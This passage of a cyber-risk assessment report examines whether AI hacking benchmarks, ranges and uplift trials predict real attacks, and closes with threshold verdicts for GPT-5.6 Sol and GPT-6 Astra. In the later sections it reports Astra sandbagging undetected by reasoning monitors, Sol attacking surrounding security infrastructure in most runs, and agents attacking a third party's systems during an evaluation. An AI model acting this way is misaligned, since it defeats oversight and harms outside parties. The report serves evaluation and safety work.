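The report should also show where every attempt ended. For model A, it would list no completions in ten attempts, all of which stopped at step 7. For model B, it would list three completions and seven others that ended after 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 steps. AISI's chart for The Last Ones shows the average and the range between the best and worst runs, which isn't enough to tell whether the runs cluster at one step. When there are too many attempts to list, a table can show how many reached each step and how many passed it. Often, few attempts will reach the late steps. If only three reach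 the last step and all fail there, the model's success rate at that step could still be as high as 63%.

A report should list guided and unguided runs in separate columns. It should also show a weighted score next to the plain count of steps, along with the weights and any gates or caps used in the score.

The report should name the hardest step that the model completed. Irregular suggests that a model that completes an expert-level step gives its users expert-level capability. An attempt that completes one such step and then fails may therefore be more worrying than one that completes a longer series of easy steps.

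## Whether test results predict real attacks

Irregular's suggestion assumes that a model that completes an expert-level step in a test would also complete it for an attacker. That depends on whether a test score predicts three separate things: success on other tests, success against real systems, and how much harm people do with the model. A score could predict success on other tests well but still be a poor guide to harm.

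### From one test to another

In April 2025, Claude failed every challenge in the qualifying round for the DEF CON hacking contest. Anthropic had expected this, because Claude had also solved nothing at PlaidCTF, another very hard contest. Two months later, in a contest among about 180 teams from technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

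So Claude's zero in one very hard contest correctly predicted its zero in another. But the two zeros were little help in predicting how it would do on easier challenges, and its first hour in the June contest was a poor predictor of how it did in the rest.

Scores also depend on how much direction the model gets about where to look. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports how Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did on ten challenges based on real, high-value flaws. They were generally very good when directed to a target, but did less well in a more realistic setting with less direction. Capture-the-flag tasks usually reveal that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, while an attacker facing a whole company may not know either of these things.

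### A real system with real flaws

Designers often plant weaknesses in cyber ranges, so a model's success may show only that it can find the kind of flaw that designers think of. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test without that problem. Over two weeks, AISI's staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform. They worked on a separate copy that held no real data but had the same defences as the live system.

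The simulated attacker started with the access of an ordinary researcher and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a way to do this in five independent steps, at a cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

This is good evidence that skill on ranges carries over to at least one real system. It is weaker evidence about outside attackers, who would first have to obtain a researcher's access. When the models only read the source code, they also reported many false or exaggerated flaws, and experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. An attacker would have to sort through them too, or let an agent try each supposed flaw and risk discovery.

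A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. In a real intrusion, an alert like that might have ended the attack if someone was watching and acted on it.

Ranges without active defenders don't test how a model performs when someone is defending the network. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a live contest in which AI agents both attacked and defended. Attackers had no significant advantage when a defence counted as successful only if it fixed the flaw and kept the service online. A model that takes over a passive network could therefore do much worse against a defended one, depending on the defender.

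### Novices with chatbots, then agents

Testing a model on its own doesn't show what people can do with it. AISI commissioned RAND to measure this in a randomised trial, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted three attack chains. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

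On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this result wasn't significant either, and it leaves out everyone who failed.

Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. This limits what the trial can show about those chains, because two groups with completion rates close to zero can't differ by much. AI may still have helped people get partway through. Novices gained most on the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

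Refusals may also have held the participants back. Models refused requests from half of those with AI access, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from chatbots with some safeguards, but an inability argument has to hold without them.

RAND's researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Their prompts were simple and contained almost no hacking knowledge. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

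RAND's conclusion that novices can now solve these challenges seems plausible, but it doesn't come from a second trial with novices. The researchers operated the agent themselves and knew what success looked like. They also noticed one model using progress that a different model had left on the target. A real attacker could benefit in the same way if a victim only partly cleaned up after an intrusion, but in a test this can make a model look faster and cheaper than it is. A tester who wants to measure each model separately has to reset the target between attempts.

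Even so, the trial's results on the harder challenges were soon out of date. The last participants finished in January 2026, and RAND's follow-up describes what AI could do by April. A developer who cited the trial as evidence that novices can't complete a complex attack would have been relying on results from people who used AI for advice, even though the agent could do the work itself.

### When a person does the failed step

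RAND's agent was not quite autonomous, because the researchers sometimes had to step in when a process hung. An automated test might have recorded those attempts as failures, even though getting past a hung process takes patience but very little knowledge of hacking.

AI agents need a skilled human partner to get past other obstacles. In one case from a study by Wiz Research and Irregular, described by SC Media, an agent worked for an hour and made about 500 tool calls without finding a way in. A human analyst searched the site more systematically, found an exposed management page that still had its default password, and gained full access in about five minutes. The researchers found that agents tend to keep repeating a failed method, while people are better at changing course. They recommend having people direct the work and AI carry it out.

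The analyst in that case finished the job alone, so the case is not a direct test of a team. In AISI's cloud exercise, the autonomous agent found the same hidden weakness as a security researcher working with a model. The argument that a partner can help a failing model succeed is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. Testers could improve the evidence by letting a person complete only the step where the model stopped, then returning control to the model. They could then report how many minutes the person helped and how much skill the step required.

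Results from a contest called NeuroGrid are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 teams that did not. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams completed at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the others. The teams had registered in one category or the other, so those with AI may have been more skilled or committed to begin with.

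Reports conflict on which teams gained most from AI. Help Net Security reports that AI's advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. For a safety case about technical non-experts, which teams benefit matters more than the overall advantage.

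An unrealistic test can exaggerate or understate the danger, depending on which features are unrealistic. The same feature can affect what a failure shows differently from what a success shows.

| Feature of the test | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| No active defenders | Real defenders might have stopped it | Strong evidence, since a defended target would be harder |
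| Planted weaknesses | A real target may have no such weakness | A real target may have an easier one |
| Access from the start | An outsider would still have to get in | Strong evidence, since an outsider would have more to do |
| No human partner | The model can do it alone | A person might do the failed step |
| One fixed target | Other targets may be harder | An attacker could pick an easier one |

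An inability argument depends on the right-hand column. The most serious problems there are that the model is tested without a human partner and that a real attacker can choose the target.

### A contrast from biology

An AI agent can take over most of the work of hacking from a novice, but in a biology laboratory the novice still has to work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helped novices with laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and 77 also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers off.

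Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Access to AI did not significantly raise the completion rate (P = 0.759), even though leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

The low completion rates make this weak evidence that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled results across tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI slightly lowering the success rate, having no effect, or greatly raising it.

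The group with AI also made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent comparisons would be, because somebody who reaches a late step has normally completed the earlier ones. But it fits with the results for cell culture, the task that most people managed. The success rate for that task was 69% with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference.

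Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why knowledge tests might overstate the help a novice gets. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial used mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating its result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to tools that automate laboratory work.

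### Asking experts what a score means

Trials are slow, and nobody can run one on a model that doesn't exist yet. SaferAI, a research organisation, asked experts instead. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes its March 2025 pilot, which used a scenario of a criminal group attacking a large American company. The experts estimated the group's chance of successfully developing and deploying malware, assuming it had already got past the earlier stages of the attack and had full access to an AI model.

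The experts saw five Cybench tasks in order of first solve time, from 7 minutes to 5 hours and 30 minutes. For each, they assumed it was the hardest task the model could solve. They had 15 minutes to read about each task, make an estimate, discuss it with their group and revise it. They also knew the baseline, a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

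Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. These figures come from very few people. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two of those could not attend and two more left after an hour. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. That left seven sets of estimates for the two easiest tasks and five for the rest.

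The experts had worked in two groups, which reached very different conclusions. These are the averages of their final estimates.

| First solve time of the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

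On the hardest task, the five final estimates were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. None falls within the reported range of 40–65%, which lies between two opposing views. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them greatly. Group B thought that capture-the-flag tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas developing real malware is messier. They also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well.

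Asking more experts might not resolve this kind of disagreement. The experts heard the reasons of others in their group before giving their final figures, so the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the harm more closely, such as uplift studies, and think building more capture-the-flag tasks won't help.

The way the question was asked may also have raised the estimates. Some participants felt pushed to give a higher number each time because the tasks got steadily harder. Participants also wanted to know how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once, and they assumed different answers.

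Neither group thought that the hardest task separated a safe model from a dangerous one. If a model solved the four-hour task but failed the hardest one, which took five and a half hours, the average estimate of the criminals' chance of success would be 48% instead of 58%, still almost twice the baseline. In group B, the estimate would be 33% instead of 38%.

### From one probability to yearly harm

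The expected harm from attacks depends on more than a group's chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by a lone amateur to spying by a leading state. Each risk model estimates yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If AI raised all four by half, the expected yearly harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴), even if the AI model solved no harder tasks than before.

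Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds.

On the scenario that both groups had rated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When each group's estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' implied a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten, even though the two groups roughly agreed on the probability of success.

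Expected harm was higher with the AI of the time than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts had assumed that AI tools would create some extra difficulty for the attackers. They had also given narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very large losses from the average. At least part of the apparent reduction in harm is probably an artefact of the method.

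Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They did not model how defenders would respond, and they assumed that attackers could get around a model's safeguards. Their human experts also said that technical skill may not be what keeps people out of ransomware, a problem no hacking test can address. Joining an established group can require a reputation and a large deposit. If requirements like these are the barrier, a model could become much better at hacking without a matching rise in the number of criminals.

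### Which task is the hardest one solved?

To use estimates like these, someone has to reduce a model's results to a single "hardest task solved". That is easy if the model solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, but real results are messier. An appendix to the December paper explains how Murray and colleagues did it for BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.

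They ranked 47 tasks by difficulty with the help of a language model. The best system they knew of, which used OpenAI's o3, had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Their rule is to add the ranks of the solved tasks, which gives 113, and then add ranks from the easiest task upward without exceeding that total. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, the system counts as having reached task 14.

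Other rules give very different answers for the same five successes. The last column shows the hardest of the ten tasks the simulated experts rated that falls within each limit.

| Rule | Level reached | Matching task among the ten rated |
|---|---|---|
| The last task before the first failure | None | None, so the baseline applies |
| The number of tasks solved | Task 5 | Second-easiest |
| The sum of the ranks, as in the paper | Task 14 | Third-easiest |
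| The hardest task solved | Task 41 | Seventh-easiest |

The paper's rule gives a little credit for solving hard tasks. A model that solved only task 47, the hardest, would count as having reached task 9. Murray and colleagues call their procedure imperfect because it assumes that the model can do some tasks it failed and can't do some that it solved.

Even a small error can change the result. The human experts had rated only five of these tasks, and the paper assigns the o3 system to one of them, a flaw in a program called LibreChat. The paper ranks that task 13th in its text but 16th in its table. If the table is right, the task is above the limit of 14, and the paper should have assigned the system to a much easier task, ranked third.

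Murray and colleagues compare three ways to estimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's limit on Cybench. The model succeeded about 99% of the time on tasks with first solve times under 21 minutes, 50% on those up to 90 minutes, and 14% on longer ones. Counting only the group it solved reliably puts its limit below 21 minutes. Counting half of the middle group, or using the overall score, puts it at 45 minutes. Murray and colleagues describe the results as almost perfectly consistent, but this is partly because the human experts had rated so few tasks. They had rated none between 11 and 45 minutes, so all three methods led to the 11-minute task.

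A fourth method, counting any success, would put the limit above 90 minutes, and that limit is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily retry. A developer should choose the method that fits the attacker described in its safety claim before seeing the scores, and should also report the results under the other methods.

### What documented attacks add

Real attacks are the most direct evidence, and there are now many more of them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. AI only assisted a person in 197 of these attacks, ran partly by itself in 67, and ran entirely by itself in 25. A test of a model working alone therefore resembles the least common kind of reported attack.

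However, the share of attacks in which AI did attack work, either partly or entirely by itself, rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. These figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed and published, and most were reported by a single independent source each. Investigators may also have become better at spotting AI, or more interested in writing about it.

The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by TechInformed, found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. This conclusion drew on laboratory failures such as losing track of progress and not recovering from simple errors.

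By September, reports described attacks in which AI had done most of the work. In *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, Shao (2026) describes attackers who took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software provider. Agents did nearly all of the work, according to Anthropic. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal seeking money used a group of agents to obtain thousands of third-party credentials. In both accounts, the number of victims or stolen credentials is more striking than the difficulty of any single step, and a ladder of separate tasks does not measure that number.

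*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out during that period, had never completed AISI's range The Last Ones. The attackers may have used other versions, so the report doesn't prove that a model that failed the range was used in a serious attack. But it does show that people were already using models below the strongest tier for harm.

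Skill at individual techniques may also be the wrong thing to measure. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* describes an analysis of 832 cases from accounts Anthropic had banned. Anthropic found that one especially dangerous attack stood out because the attackers used an agent to coordinate their techniques, rather than because they used many techniques. The standard catalogue of attack techniques has no entry for such coordination. Murray and colleagues built their nine risk models from the same catalogue, so those models may underestimate the risk from an agent that is only average at each step but very good at choosing the next one.

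None of these records can show how well a test score predicts harm. To find that out, researchers would need to know how often attackers failed, which models they used, and how those models had scored. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and the database names a model in only 119 of its 289 entries. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's report also gives no overall figures for the scale of misuse. AI companies have some of the missing information in their logs. They could compare how far attackers got with different models and publish the totals without revealing how any attack worked.

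## A worked assessment: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. It rated Sol below Critical, the highest hacking threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and decided that Astra had reached Critical. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in a test suite that Irregular ran on both, so an assessor who looked only at that result would have given the two models the same rating.

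### The threshold and OpenAI's decisions

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Anyone who claims that a model is below Critical therefore has to show that it can do neither.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rates Sol as High, one level below Critical. OpenAI's reason is that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, according to OpenAI, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but never assembled a full working one. Browsers are a suitable test because they are hardened systems of the kind the Critical threshold describes. OpenAI limited the finding to the conditions it had tested. It added that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people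 might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for releasing Sol in phases.

After its doubts in August, OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later with the stronger safeguards that the rating requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most direct evidence, from one test on a hardened browser and another on the core of a hardened operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas.

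Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released version, so the exploit was not yet enough to show that Astra met the threshold. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system in no more than 12 hours.

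Some of OpenAI's other evidence was weaker. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI thinks the model's prior exposure to those flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

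The first condition requires "many" hardened systems, but the expert-led tests cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's conclusion is persuasive because the two targets are very different and both are hard, though generalizing from two systems to many took some judgement.

### Do FrontierCyber's levels order difficulty?

Both models scored zero on the top level of Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a suite of challenges built from real software, phones, routers and other systems, with their usual defences where the environment allows. The model gets an objective, such as reading a protected file, and a hidden flag proves that it succeeded. Irregular plants no flaws and does not know the solution in advance. It sorts the challenges into four levels by predicted difficulty, based on features such as how much scrutiny the code has already had, which protections are in place, and how many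 steps an attack would probably need.

Irregular ran Sol and Astra on the same version of the suite, which had 226 challenges. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0 of 7 |

If the levels ordered difficulty well, the percentages would fall from left to right. Sol's percentages rise slightly over the first three levels, while Astra's drop sharply after Easy and then rise again. Between Easy and Hard challenges, Sol's reversal rate is 56%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from an order unrelated to difficulty. Astra's is 27%, so challenges labeled Easy do tend to be easier for Astra than those labeled Hard. But between Medium and Hard challenges, Astra's reversal rate is 60%.

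The gap between Medium and Hard could be due to chance. Even with 100 challenges at each level, close to the most the suite could hold, a gap of nine points in either direction would appear by chance about 18% of the time. So the results don't show that Medium challenges are harder than Hard ones, and they give no sign that Hard ones are harder for either model.

Irregular warns that a single predicted score can be wrong in this way and recommends judging a model on the whole suite. Prediction is hard here because nobody knows which flaw the model will have to find, or whether there is one. If the target has no flaw that would let a model achieve the objective, every model will fail, however capable. Failure on one of these challenges is therefore weaker evidence of inability than failure on a task with a known solution.

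A single ability score doesn't describe the difference between the two models well either. Under a Rasch model, replacing Sol with Astra should multiply the odds of success by roughly the same factor at every level. The actual factors are about 10 on Easy challenges, 2.4 on Medium and 3.1 on Hard. Astra's improvements evidently help much more with some targets than with others, so its results on the lower levels are a poor predictor of its performance on Elite challenges.

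A model's score on FrontierCyber also depends on the version of the suite and when the test is run. Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, says that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. On the version used for the comparison with Astra, it solved 15%. Irregular updates the suite to match real systems, so challenges get easier when flaws become public and harder when vendors improve their defences. It considers two models' scores comparable only if it ran both on the same version at the same time. Its report on Astra confirms that both models ran on the same version but doesn't give the dates. The models had no public internet access in these tests, so newly published flaws probably explain little of a gap as large as 34 against 86.

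### What the shared zero shows

If the seven Elite challenges are a fair sample of what Irregular would call Elite, a model that fails all seven might still be able to solve up to 35% of such challenges. That limit is the same for both models, which is one reason their scores of zero can't be used to compare them.

Astra's zero is fairly good evidence that Elite challenges are harder for it than Hard ones. If they were no harder, Astra, which solves 39% of Hard challenges, would have had only a 3% chance of missing all seven Elite challenges. Sol, which solves 17% of Hard challenges, would have had a 27% chance, so its zero is weaker evidence. Sol's result is consistent with Elite challenges being harder, but also with the Elite label meaning no more for Sol than the other three labels seem to.

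Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts saw it succeed against two hardened ones. The targets may have differed, since Irregular has not described its Elite challenges in enough detail to compare them. The testing conditions also differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of subagents, and let the browser test run for 41 hours in total, while Irregular worked in an isolated environment. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra broke into part of a common browser whose sandbox Irregular had switched off. A real attack would also have had to escape the sandbox, which Astra did in OpenAI's browser test.

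An assessor can rate Astra without deciding which explanation is right. The official release of a widely used browser is the kind of hardened system the threshold describes, so a working exploit against it counts regardless of how the model does on seven other challenges.

A developer who used Astra's Elite score of zero to argue that the model lacks a capability would also have to show that it was trying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors that read its reasoning. Nothing suggests that it did so in Irregular's tests, but reading its reasoning is no longer enough to rule that out.

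Irregular's other two suites show what changed between the models better than the Elite level does. Each CyScenarioBench challenge is a long attack with several stages, so it resembles the second condition for Critical. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and Sol solved six.

The third suite has 22 short tasks in three areas: network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evasion, which means avoiding detection by security tools. Astra succeeded on every attempt in the first two areas but solved only 20 of the 22 tasks, so the two it never solved must be evasion tasks. It averaged 52% on evasion, against 51% for Sol. In the earlier round of tests, Sol had solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once. If those were the same tasks, Sol had solved two that Astra did not, despite being the weaker model.

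### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is the best test of the second condition. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. The range imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research.

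| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly on the second condition. There is now evidence on both conditions for GPT-6 Astra, from two testers.

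The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

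Because of these limits, Astra's successes don't show that it could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The successes also don't show that Astra could have stayed hidden from a security team, and Irregular's evasion scores are a reason to doubt that it could do so reliably.

Most of the same limits make Sol's failures more informative, because it failed despite having a head start, no opponents and no safeguards that would make it refuse. The Astra models' 23 successes also show that the range can be solved, which was uncertain beforehand because it has no planted route.

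The strength of the evidence about Sol still depends on how many attempts it made, how long each one lasted and how far it got. Thesis9's account gives none of these details, but it does report AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The number of attempts Sol made matters little for comparing the models. Eleven successes in eleven runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is at least 76%. A model with that rate would fail three times in a row only about 1% of the time, so even three failures would show that Sol is weaker. Three failures would not show that Sol's success rate is close to zero, though. To judge that, an assessor would need to know how many attempts Sol made.

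The time limit could matter more. GPT-6 Astra's successes took a median of 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have turned at least six of the eleven into failures. Sol's failures are weak evidence that it couldn't finish if AISI stopped its attempts that early. They are much stronger evidence if Sol had several days and spent them repeating methods that had already failed.

Results from easier ranges set a lower bound on Sol's ability. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. So Sol can sustain a long attack, and its limit lies somewhere between that range and Zero Energy. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder but can't say by how much.

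### From one model to the next

In July, a forecaster trying to predict Astra's capabilities could have compared Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Irregular found Sol only slightly stronger. The two models scored almost the same on the short tasks, and Sol's successes cost as much as GPT-5.5's or slightly more. GPT-5.5 had also found the most serious flaws that Sol found in real systems. Projecting that trend, the forecaster would have expected another small improvement.

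Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, and Irregular estimates that each success across its test suites cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. OpenAI also tested the models internally on 22 components like those it uses to contain its own models, and Sol broke one while Astra broke ten. Less than a month after publishing Sol's rating, OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical.

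This doesn't make the July rating wrong. OpenAI had claimed that Sol could not complete attacks on hardened targets, and Sol's failures on Zero Energy, published by AISI almost five months later, fit that claim. The failures were evidence about Sol under the conditions tested, which did not include the next model's training or design.

The claim about Sol does depend on its failures, though, so an assessor should check that Sol's failed attempts on hardened targets did not end with it trying to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Sol did this in 56% of runs without production safeguards on a test that OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation during which agents had attacked a third party's systems.

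### Two verdicts

The following verdicts describe the position in early December 2026. Neither uses the Elite results as evidence.

For GPT-5.6 Sol:

- Claim: Working without human help, GPT-5.6 Sol is below OpenAI's Critical threshold. This does not mean that it is safe without safeguards.
- Evidence: In OpenAI's tests, it never produced a complete exploit for a hardened browser. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy with its safeguards off and more access than AISI intended, on a range that two later models solved in every completed run.
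- Remaining doubt: A low but real success rate is possible, and AISI's figures for attempts, time and tokens must accompany this verdict so that readers can judge how low. Sol has found serious unknown flaws in real systems, including one in a widely used database that Irregular thinks would take an experienced practitioner several days. A skilled person might be able to supply the steps that Sol can't do.
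- Expiry: The verdict lapses if Sol completes one attack on a hardened target with any tools or budget, if anybody trains it further, or after three months without a retest. It does not cover GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol for security work, or any later model. GPT-6.2 Sol has nearly the same name, and OpenAI rates it Critical.

The three-month limit is a matter of judgement. Sol won't change unless someone retrains it, but the tools around it will, and so will the amount of computing an attacker can afford.

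For GPT-6 Astra:

- Claim: GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, and OpenAI should develop and release it only with the safeguards that the threshold requires.
- Evidence: It found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits for both, without ideas from the experts who supervised it. It also took over the Zero Energy network in all 11 completed runs.
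- Remaining doubt: The tests don't establish how many hardened systems it could break, whether it could enter a network like Zero Energy from outside, or whether it could avoid an active security team. None of these doubts is large enough to put it back below the threshold.
- Expiry: The passage of time alone does not end this verdict, because the model has already done what the threshold describes. An assessor should reopen it if OpenAI retrains the model to remove the ability, or if defences improve so much that the model fails against current targets with at least as much time and help as before. Any statement about what Astra can't do, including evade defenders, lapses as soon as its tools or budget improve.
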